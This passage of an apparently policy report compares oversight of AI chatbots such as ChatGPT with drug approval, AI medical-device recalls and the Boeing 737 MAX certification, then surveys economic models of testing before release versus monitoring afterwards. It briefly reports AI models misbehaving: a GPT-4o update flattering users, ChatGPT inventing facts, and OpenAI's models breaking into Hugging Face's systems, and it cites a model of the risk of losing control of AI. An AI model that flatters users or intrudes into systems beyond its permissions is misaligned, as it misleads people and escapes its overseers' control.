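Later studies complicate the link between faster approval and safety problems. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs* reports an association between accelerated approval and later safety events, but not for the FDA's other fast programmes. It adds that drugs tested on fewer people before approval were generally no more likely to have safety events later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a later safety action. That figure is not comparable with the 32% because it includes ordinary new warnings on the label. Only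 two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor medicines and to order new studies after approval. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared medicines approved before and after the change took effect. The FDA took a safety action within five years for 20.7% of the earlier group and 14.4% of the later one, a difference that chance could explain. Among the medicines it acted on within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This may mean the FDA now notices problems sooner, but the researchers found no clear effect on timing across all the medicines.

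### How many side effects go unreported

Once a medicine is approved, authorities rely mainly on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected side effects. The Netherlands, Britain and Denmark set up the first such systems in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. The World Health Organization started an international programme after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

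*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for side effects and compared what they found with the reports that reached the authorities. In the median study, 94% of the side effects went unreported. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

Even severe drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% of them, about 27, reached the national reporting programme. One Australian centre did better, filing reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*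 that an earlier review had strongly linked under-reporting to what health workers know and think about reporting.

Because the gap varies, an authority can't reliably estimate cases by multiplying the reports by about 17, as it could if the gap were always 94%. In the middle half of the studies, the gap ranged from 82% to 98%, so 60 reports could stand for anything between about 330 and 3,000 cases. A newspaper article may also cause a jump in reports when the drug is no more dangerous than before. Reports work best for reactions that are rare without the drug, because even six cases look odd. Six extra heart attacks among a million patients would go unnoticed among the thousands that happen anyway.

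The same is probably true of complaints that ChatGPT made someone depressed or lonely, since both conditions are common among people who have never used a chatbot.

### Devices cleared by similarity

The FDA's rules for most medical devices are lighter. Under a route called 510(k), the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and need not test it on patients. The older device may have reached the market in the same way. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in the evidence can therefore pass from one device to the next. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2022, when it judged ChatGPT's faults acceptable partly because GPT-3 had the same kinds of fault.

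*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's list of recalls. Makers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. A recall can mean a repair or a software correction as well as removal from the market. The 60 devices had 182 recall events between them, 109 of which concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement.

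Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Even so, the researchers estimate that 96.6% of AI devices got through that year without a recall. The early clustering suggests that many of the faults could have been found at clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

That last result is less certain than it looks. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 AI devices, of which makers had recalled 43, after a median of 458 days. The raw figures pointed the same way, with recalls of 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank after adjustment for other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no earlier warning signs, the estimated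 chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely.

A reported clinical study can also give little information about how a device performs in patients of different sexes and ages. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an earlier analysis of 903 devices, found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study. Only one of these studies gave results by sex, and only two gave results by age.

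Ren and colleagues found that makers recalled devices with reported use problems more often than other devices. Authorities had received reports of 31 devices that people had used in ways the maker did not expect, or had failed to use as expected. Makers recalled 12 of these (39%), compared with 3.6% of the other devices. Some of the reports may describe the same faults that led to the recalls, so the link is partly circular. But even a program with one narrow medical purpose, used by trained staff, has problems because people use it differently than its maker expected.

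Recalls, like incident reports, undercount faults because somebody has to notice a fault and act on it. Lee and colleagues found that companies listed on a stock exchange made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, and they suggest that investors' demand for quick launches may explain the difference. Listed companies may also sell more units and have more customers who complain. The researchers could not count corrections that makers issued as ordinary software updates, which is how chatbot companies fix almost all faults.

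### Changes approved in advance

An AI device raises a question that a pill does not, because the maker may want to retrain it every few months. A fresh application for each update would be slow, while free updating would make the original clearance meaningless. Since the end of 2022, American law has expressly allowed a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews both together. The plan has three parts:

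- a description of the changes the maker expects to make;
- the method by which it will develop and test each change, including the results a change must achieve;
- an assessment of the risks and benefits of the changes.

The maker can then release any update within the plan without asking again. A change outside the plan normally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider described in advance, but for most high-risk systems no outside body reviews the description.

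Suppose a program finds tumours in breast scans, and its maker plans to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan might allow a release only if the new version finds at least 90% of the tumours in a set of test scans. If the set contains 200 tumours, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a version with a true detection rate of 88% will often pass. If the plan instead allowed each version's detection rate to be one point lower than the previous version's, the rate could fall five points over five updates without breaking a rule. The maker should therefore compare every version with the one the FDA cleared.

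Such a plan would have required OpenAI to write down, before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which results would stop a release. It would have prevented the update's flattery only if it had included a limit on flattery.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes.

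Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the plane's nose down automatically in certain conditions. Boeing had added it because the new model's larger engines changed how the plane handled. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air, although the plane had two. In each crash that sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

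The fullest inquiry is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It describes how Boeing employees called authorized representatives checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. Several people at the company knew of the danger years before the crashes.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
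| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume four seconds. |
| 2013 | Employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. |
| 2015 | An authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. |
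| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the redesign. |
| 2016 | An authorized representative raised the risk of repeated activation inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA. |

Four authorized representatives knew of the 2012 result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus, and programme managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorized representatives, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

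Democratic staff wrote the report, but other inquiries support its main points. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, also found undue pressure on Boeing's checkers and described the FAA's involvement as limited, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that they knew too little about MCAS. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) adds that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators.

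The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed established procedures, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee also documented cases in which people did not share information, and noted that some of these broke no rule. These findings are troubling for anyone designing a self-assessment, because a company can complete every step without the decision-maker learning what the testers know.

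The inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* credits the FAA with a historically excellent safety record. The FAA built much of that record while delegating checks, so the case doesn't show that delegation always fails. The FAA also had the power to refuse the plane, though it could have used that power only if it had known what to ask, so outside approval failed as well as the maker's own checks.

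Monitoring failed too. The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a third pilot in the cockpit worked out that the crew could cut power to the control that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded some of the warnings in the maintenance log but left out this remedy, so the next crew never learned of it. The FAA let the MAX keep flying for 135 days after the first crash. It grounded the plane three days after the second, when China, the EU and Canada had already acted. Plane crashes are highly visible and investigators recover detailed flight data, so the delay came from deciding what the evidence meant and what to do about it.

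### How far ChatGPT resembles these products

The comparison with the 737 MAX is strongest for checks made inside the company. As at Boeing, OpenAI's staff check a product that their employer is in a hurry to sell, and managers can overrule them. The comparison with medicines holds for harms that are rare or slow to appear.

The comparison with drug approval fails because a general AI model has so many uses. The FDA approves a drug for particular illnesses, and trials measure its effect on them. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that older medical AI also had one task, such as spotting lung cancer on a scan, whereas a general model may be used for thousands. They cite a review of more than 760 studies evaluating language models in health care, which found that researchers focused on accuracy and paid too little attention to safety and usefulness.

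Drugs also stay the same for decades, whereas OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT 21 months later, in February 2026. Downing and colleagues' median of 4.2 years to the first safety event is more than twice as long. Monitoring that slow would have produced findings about GPT-4o long after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

A prescriber can refuse a drug to a patient at special risk, limit the dose and ask about side effects at the next visit. Prescribers report few of the side effects they see, but people who confide in ChatGPT have no one in that role. Researchers also have no agreed measure of harm from chatbots. They still dispute how to tell unhealthy dependence from frequent use, whereas doctors can diagnose liver failure with a blood test.

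ChatGPT is easier to correct and monitor than these older products. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o for everyone, while 59% of the recalls that Lee and colleagues counted were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. OpenAI also has a record of nearly everything that users and the model wrote, whereas a drug authority may see only 6% of side effects and often can't tell how many people took the drug. Outsiders can't read OpenAI's records, but an authority with access to even anonymous totals could spot a change within days that a drug regulator would need years to find.

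### An approval agency for AI

AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called in October 2026 for an approval system modelled on the FDA's, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Under such a system, a developer could not release a new model until an agency judged it safe enough.

The best argument for requiring an agency's approval before release is that it would put the burden of proof on the developer. Drug companies run large trials because they cannot sell the drug without them, and no AI developer has a comparable reason to spend months studying how a chatbot affects its users. An agency could also insist on repairs, as could any outside assessor with the power to refuse approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims now rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from assessors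 they have chosen.

The American government firmly opposes an "FDA for AI". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, told a G20 meeting in September 2026 that such a body would be "a disaster", according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026). He argued that new medicines and aircraft can take years to win approval, while AI companies release new models every two months. He added that laws on fraud, discrimination, privacy and defective products already apply to AI.

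His point about speed is serious. Even a review of 200 days, quick by the FDA's standards, would end after the developer had finished three newer models. Delay also harms people who would have benefited from a better model, and an agency that fears blame for a harmful approval may give that harm too little weight. His point about existing laws is weaker, because most of them help people only after they have been harmed, and often slowly, as in the Raines' case against OpenAI.

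An agency could avoid reviewing every model from the beginning, though, by approving limits in advance, as the FDA does for AI devices, and examining only the changes that exceed them. Lee and colleagues also suggest a clearance for devices that expires unless the maker supplies confirming data. For a chatbot, this would allow early release while requiring the company to study the effects. Both ideas depend on a measurable standard, which exists for finding tumours and for some dangerous abilities, but hardly exists for a chatbot's effect on its users' lives.

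OpenAI and MIT's trial of ChatGPT was about as large as a typical drug trial but far too small to detect a rise in psychosis. An approval agency that copied the FDA's methods would therefore probably have approved GPT-4o.

The 737 MAX case also suggests that an agency may approve whatever a maker presents if it understands the product less well than the maker does. AI companies employ most of the people who understand the newest models, so an agency would have to hire or borrow some of them.

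The US government has been considering something in between. In early July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, an outgoing White House adviser, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Two weeks later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent body to vet models with the industry's help. The body would resemble FINRA, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, is funded by them and is overseen by a government agency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the success of such a body would depend on the details of its design. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, preferred independent standards and audits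 to a regulator under White House control.

A body of this kind could hire specialists more easily and change its tests more quickly than a government department. But it would depend for money and information on the companies it supervised, much as Boeing's authorized representatives depended on Boeing. The 737 MAX inquiries suggest that, at a minimum, anyone who checks a model should be free to take a concern directly to the public authority without the developer's permission.

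## What economic models say about checking before and after release

Economists have modelled the choice between checks before release and monitoring afterwards, first for accidents, medicines and company mergers, and more recently for AI. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of a harm and whether anyone can undo it.

### A worked example

Suppose a product gives users benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. With a probability of 0.2, it also does harm worth 30 per period, and nobody knows beforehand whether it will. The developer could spend the first period on a test that always detects the harm, then release the product in the second period only if it passes. This policy has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

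The developer could instead release the product at once and withdraw it after one period if harm appears. The first period is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4, and the chance that the product is safe adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 in the second. Withdrawal may not end all the harm, because copies of a picture stay in circulation or a user remains ill. If a share *s* of the harm continues, the total is

4 + 8 − 0.2 × 30 × *s* = 12 − 6*s*.

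Releasing first is therefore better than the perfect test if *s* is below two thirds. If the test catches only half of harmful products, the chance that a product is harmful and passes is 0.1, and the test is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 30) = 6. Releasing first is better than this test for any *s* below 1.

These results depend on the numbers chosen. If the harm were 40 a period, releasing first would be worth 10 − 8*s*, and the perfect test would be better once *s* exceeded a quarter. The results also depend on the test taking a whole period, the same time users need to reveal the harm. If withdrawal ends the harm completely, a perfect test is better than releasing first whenever it takes less than half the time users need. A tester could have checked 600 of Grok's pictures in a day or so, while the public took about a week to see what was happening, so testing first would have been the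 better choice.

A developer can also do both. The last row of the table combines a short, imperfect test with withdrawal after one period on the market.

| Policy | *s* = 0 | *s* = 1/3 | *s* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test lasting one period | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Test lasting one period that catches half of harmful products | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Release at once, withdraw if harm appears | 12 | 10 | 8 |
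| Test lasting a tenth of a period that catches half, then release and withdraw if harm appears | 13.2 | 12.3 | 11.4 |

The combination gives the best result in every column because the test is quick, even though it misses half of the harmful products. However, the example has an ethical limit because it adds up the small benefits to many people and subtracts the grave harm to a few, so it can favour a release that the people harmed would never have accepted.

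### Liability and safety rules

An older debate is about whether to use safety rules or liability, which makes a company pay for harm after it happens. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

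In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed why liability and regulation each fall short alone. Suppose a company can prevent $100 million of harm by spending $40 million. It will spend the money if it expects to pay for all the harm, but not if only 30% of the victims sue and win, because it then expects to pay only $30 million. A safety rule could force it to act, but a regulator with imperfect information will demand too much of some companies and too little of others. Shavell concluded that neither approach is always better and that using both is generally best.

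OpenAI's greater knowledge about ChatGPT is a reason to rely on liability, although the threat of lawsuits also gives the company a reason to measure less. Many victims will also never sue, because they don't realise a chatbot has harmed them or can't prove it. OpenAI could probably afford to compensate a few families, but no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, the economist Gans finds that remedies after the fact, particularly liability, outperform prior restrictions in many scenarios. Courts can use evidence that did not exist at release, which is an advantage when risks emerge late, though a smaller one if a judgment takes years.

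### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018; final version 2022) models a product from its first tests to its possible withdrawal from the market. The developer pays for tests, and each result changes the estimated probability that the product is good. The developer abandons the product if this probability falls below one threshold and releases it if the probability rises above a second. Evidence continues to arrive after release, and the product should leave the market if the probability falls below a third threshold.

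In the model, the developer earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one. Without regulation, it would release every product immediately and never withdraw any. An authority can regulate the developer through liability, the power to order withdrawals, or the power to both approve products and order withdrawals.

The best mix of approval standards, withdrawal standards and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the developer. If that benefit is small, the authority should set both standards at the level best for society and add liability to discourage the developer from testing poor products for too long in the hope of a lucky result. If the benefit is large, liability may discourage the developer from pursuing a useful product, so the authority should drop liability and set more lenient standards.

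A regulator's power to withdraw a product can also improve the checks before release. A developer whose product barely meets the standard could lose it after a little bad news, so it has a reason to wait for stronger evidence. Henry and colleagues show that if testing is cheap enough, this threat leads to a later release than liability does, even when both lead to withdrawal at the same point. The Garante's power to stop ChatGPT could work this way, but only on a company that expects the regulator to use it, and OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to become a consumer service.

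The model is less convincing for aircraft. Henry and colleagues contrast the years of trials for drugs with the less than two years of testing before the Boeing 737 MAX was approved, and suggest that aviation relies more on the threat of large damages. But Boeing faced that threat and still built a faulty plane. In the model, the developer is a single decision-maker and all evidence is public, whereas some Boeing employees knew of the danger and the FAA did not.

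In Henry and colleagues' model, developers are exempt from liability only where an authority approves products and can withdraw them. Nobody approves a general chatbot before release. OpenAI might argue that ChatGPT's large benefits to the public justify exempting the company from liability, but that would leave a much weaker system than the one they recommend.

### When a regulator should promise not to look again

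*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models the regulation of a product whose effects nobody can know until it is in use. A regulator can block the product, or allow it and review it after one period. Reversing the approval then has a cost, such as that of breaking up two merged companies.

The regulator will reverse its approval only if the future harm exceeds the cost of reversal. Suppose reversal costs 20, and the rest of the product's life counts for five times as much as the first period. The regulator will then withdraw the product only if it does net harm of more than 4 per period. A product that does net harm of 3 will stay on the market, although a regulator that knew of the harm beforehand would have blocked it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren conclude that a regulator should block a product in advance only if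 the product is harmful on average and approval is costly to reverse. If reversal costs little, even a product with a negative expected value may be worth allowing for a while, because the regulator learns whether it is beneficial. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for allowing it.

A later review can also discourage useful products. Suppose a product is equally likely to benefit society by 10 a period or harm it by 8, and the company earns 1 a period either way. Undoing the release costs the company 6. If the regulator will review the product after the first period, the company earns 1 in that period and then has an even chance of earning another 1 or paying 6 to undo the release. It expects to lose 1.5 overall, so it doesn't release the product and society gains nothing. If the regulator promises not to review the product, the company releases it and society can expect a gain of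 2 over the two periods. Compensating the company for its expected loss would be better still, because the regulator could keep the review and society could expect a gain of 3.

Such a promise helps only if the company gains less from the product than society does and would lose a good deal from reversal. A routine ChatGPT update does not meet the second condition, since OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about a day. OpenAI would lose much more from a ban on the whole service, but the prospect of one has not visibly discouraged it from offering ChatGPT in Europe.

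Companies can also deliberately make a decision harder to reverse. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which began integrating its systems with WhatsApp's after buying it, making a later break-up harder. In their model, the case for a check before release is stronger when a company might make reversal harder. Chatbots may become hard to withdraw even without such a plan, as OpenAI found when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o and users had become attached to it.

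### Whether slow adoption teaches anything

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues for adopting a powerful new technology slowly. In the paper's model, the technology raises growth in every sector of the economy but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted it can't give it up. The harm grows with the technology's capabilities.

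Society becomes more confident as time passes without a disaster. If μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at the rate

λ × μ × (1 − μ).

This formula does not include the number of users, so society learns as much by waiting as by using the technology. Waiting also exposes fewer sectors to irreversible harm.

In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. A sector that has adopted the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the possible harm grows too, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large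 benefits still to come.

These numbers are only illustrative. Learning is slow by assumption, since a year without disaster lowers the probability only from 20% to about 19.2%. In the slower-growing case, no sector should adopt the technology for about 18 years, partly because it starts out no better than the old one. But ChatGPT's users found it useful immediately, and its faults began to appear within days.

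Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because he models learning differently. He assumes that a harm can show up only in use, and that the chance of noticing it rises with the share of people who use the product. People therefore learn nothing about the harm by waiting. If they can give up the product once they know of the harm, wide early use reveals it sooner.

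The worked example illustrates this if the probability of harm rises to 0.4 and no test is available. Releasing now has an expected loss of 2 in the first period and an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the second, for a net gain of 4. A regulator who expects the product to do more harm than good should therefore still allow it for one period. However, a perfect test would be worth 6, so the argument holds only if no good test is available.

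If users can't give the product up, any harm from early release lasts. At a probability of 0.3, releasing it to everyone is worth 2, and waiting one period and then releasing it with no new information is worth 1. Under Gans's assumption about learning, the best policy is to start with about 58% of users, which is worth about 3. This supports staged release, and the case is stronger for ChatGPT than for most products because 5% of its users are already many millions of people. If 5% are enough to reveal the harm with certainty, starting with them is worth about 6.75, close to the 7 from a perfect test.

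Gans calls learning without public use "lab learning" and thinks it works less well where a product changes how people behave. A laboratory study of students using a chatbot for one essay, for example, cannot easily show what happens to teaching once every student has a chatbot. Acemoglu and Lensman anticipate this concern, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They concede that society might learn something from early adoption, and suggest experiments in a few sectors.

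The cases suggest that each assumption is right for different harms. Learning that software could undress women in photos did not require millions of Grok users. Measuring a rise in psychosis might take tens of thousands of users, but not hundreds of millions. Harm that builds up over months takes time to appear, however many people use the product.

Both models support some regulation. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt the technology too early when they bear only part of the harm. They suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes on expected harm are inadequate because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. They recommend that the regulator choose between immediate release and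 a limited trial. If it chooses a trial, it would use the results to decide whether the product reaches the public.

### Whether the company or the regulator should investigate

In most of these models, evidence arrives without anyone having to decide who should look for it. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) focuses on that decision. A company can spend its limited resources on developing its product or on finding out whether the product is harmful. More investigation lowers the chance of finishing the product. The regulator can investigate only after the product reaches the market, and both the company's and the regulator's findings become public.

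The efficient arrangement gives most of the investigating to the regulator or the company, depending on who can do it more cheaply. The regulator should investigate if diverting even a small amount of resources would ruin the company's chances, and Figueroa and colleagues place aircraft in this group. The company should investigate if it can spare the resources and the regulator would struggle to understand the product, as they argue is the case for digital platforms.

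The regulator in the model cares about consumers but not the company's profit, so on its own it would be too cautious. The law can correct this with three tools: fines when the harm is known, a limit on the regulator's budget for investigation, and rules on whether it may ban a product without proof of harm. The right settings depend on the expected harm.

| Expected harm | Fines | Ban without proof | Budget |
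|---|---|---|---|
| Below the benefit to consumers | Any level | Irrelevant | Limited to the efficient amount |
| Above the benefit to consumers but below the total benefit, including profit | High enough to offset the regulator's bias | Forbidden | Limited to the efficient amount |
| Above the total benefit | The company's whole profit | Allowed | Limited to the efficient amount |

These settings make the regulator act efficiently, but they also remove the company's reason to investigate. In the first two rows, a product of unknown risk stays on the market. The company keeps its full profit if nobody finds anything, while evidence of harm can only bring a fine or a ban. In the last row, the regulator bans a product of unknown risk, so the company might want to prove that its product is acceptable, but the fine would then take all its profit.

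The result for the last row depends on an unusual "fine" that applies even to a product that turns out to be harmless, because the regulator would otherwise have too little reason to discover that a product is safe. It works more like a licence fee that takes all the profit. The AI Act, by contrast, does not fine a company for investigating its product and finding it safe. The result for the first two rows is closer to the chatbot market, where a product of unknown risk stays on sale and evidence of harm brings lawsuits.

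A government that wants companies to investigate must therefore accept a less efficient regulator. Figueroa and colleagues show that when the expected harm exceeds the benefit to consumers, the government can get a company to investigate by letting the regulator ban products without proof, keeping fines moderate, and limiting the regulator's own investigations. The company then investigates to avoid a likely ban. If the expected harm is smaller, none of these three tools can persuade the company to investigate.

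In their numerical example, consumers gain 1 from the product and society as a whole gains 2. When the expected harm is 1.49, the company should ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigation. Under the best available rules it spends nothing, because getting it to investigate would require distorting the regulator's decisions, which would do more harm than the investigation is worth. When the expected harm is 1.65, the distortion becomes worthwhile and the company spends 38%.

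Competition usually makes each company investigate less. In another example, a company without rivals spends 47.5% of its resources on investigation. When two companies compete and luck plays little part in who wins the market, neither spends anything. If luck plays a larger part, each spends up to 30.8%, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is 52.1%, higher than with a single company. Chatbot developers may be closer to the case with little luck if they believe that a few weeks' delay will decide who leads. Figueroa and colleagues mention that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team studying long-term risks and did not deliver it.

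The main difficulty in applying the model to ChatGPT is that Figueroa and colleagues study mainly products that a company cannot easily modify after finding a harm, such as asbestos and lead paint. They include social media platforms in this group, which is debatable. A company that discovers asbestos is dangerous should stop selling it, but when OpenAI discovers that an update flatters users, it can restore the old version and keep its customers.

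A company that can repair its product has a reason to investigate it for harm, which the model largely leaves out. Suppose the product earns 4, has a 0.2 chance of being harmful, and has a 0.5 chance of being banned if it is harmful. The company expects to lose 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4. If it can find the fault early and repair it for 1, its expected repair bill is 0.2, so it would pay up to 0.2 for the investigation. The incentive disappears if the harm is profitable and nobody else is likely to discover it. This may explain why OpenAI repaired the obvious flattery within days but took much longer to measure emotional reliance.

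### A limit on the speed of scaling

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scale could mean the number of users or the size of the models the company trains. The company can stop scaling up but cannot scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

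The regulator does not know exactly what the company has learned or how strongly it wants to gamble. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that gives society the highest expected benefit under the least favourable combination of those unknowns. That rule is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it.

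The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. In the worst case, the company knows nothing more than the regulator, and no rule can do better than this cap. If the company does know more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Because the company is more willing to gamble than society is, it will hold back only for a reason that society would also accept. The cap therefore limits the company's risk-taking but still allows extra caution, which benefits society.

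Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among rules with the same guarantee, this simple cap is the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Other rules can match the guarantee at the start, for example by adding payments that encourage the company to scale up to the cap. But the regulator would later do better to remove those payments, and a company that expected this would change its behaviour in advance.

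A cap on ChatGPT's users could have started at 100,000, the highest guess OpenAI's employees made for the first week. Rising tenfold each month, the cap would have reached 10 million after two months, while UBS estimated that ChatGPT actually had 100 million users by then. The regulator could have raised the cap faster if few problems appeared, or held it steady while OpenAI dealt with ChatGPT's invented facts and missing age check. OpenAI limited its own release in a similar way in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in four steps.

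The proof assumes that the company cannot reduce its scale, which is too pessimistic for a model on OpenAI's own servers but accurate for published weights. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee may also not have the best average result, so a cautious cap could delay a safe product for millions of people. The economic model includes only one company. In a competitive market, a cap on OpenAI alone would send users to its rivals, so the regulator would have to cap them all. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

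They also doubt that AI needs such limits yet. In the version of 2 June 2026, they write that the 2023 call for a pause seems premature in hindsight because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm". That claim was already debatable after Grok's images in January. Less than six weeks after the June version, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

A second purpose of a speed limit can be to give researchers time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if researchers do so. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks how much safer the technology would become in that time. He considers a regulator that promises both to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival does not catch up.

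Without new safety research, the most advanced model in Gan's scenario would pose about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the company's computing power, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Development can last 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Even that may not be enough, because the company also needs computing power for development. Gan took the main inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The calculation is more useful for showing what a regulator needs to know than for setting a limit.

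### How well the assumptions fit the cases

The models differ on three points that matter for ChatGPT.

| Model | How people learn of the harm | Whether anyone can reverse the release | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | Tests before release, then use | Yes, by withdrawal | Everyone |
| Ottaviani and Wickelgren | Use | Yes, at a cost | Everyone, or only the company in one version |
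| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | Only in some sectors | Everyone |
| Gans | Use, compared with laboratory tests | Both cases | The regulator |
| Figueroa and colleagues | Investigation by the company or the regulator | Yes, by a ban | Everyone, once somebody finds it |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Use and time | No | The company knows at least as much as the regulator |

Reversing a release doesn't necessarily undo the harm it caused. In Grok's case, 29% of the sampled images of children were still on X after the restrictions. If every image did equal harm while it remained online, *s* in the worked example would be at least 0.29, and higher if people had saved copies. When harm is permanent, as with a death, even a low-cost reversal protects only future users. That is a reason to test for permanent harms before release, even if monitoring afterwards would cost less overall.

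OpenAI can modify ChatGPT far more easily than most of these economic models assume, which favours early release and learning from use. But restoring an earlier version corrects only the faults that the update introduced. OpenAI could not have stopped ChatGPT from inventing facts by going back from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3, because GPT-3 invented them too.

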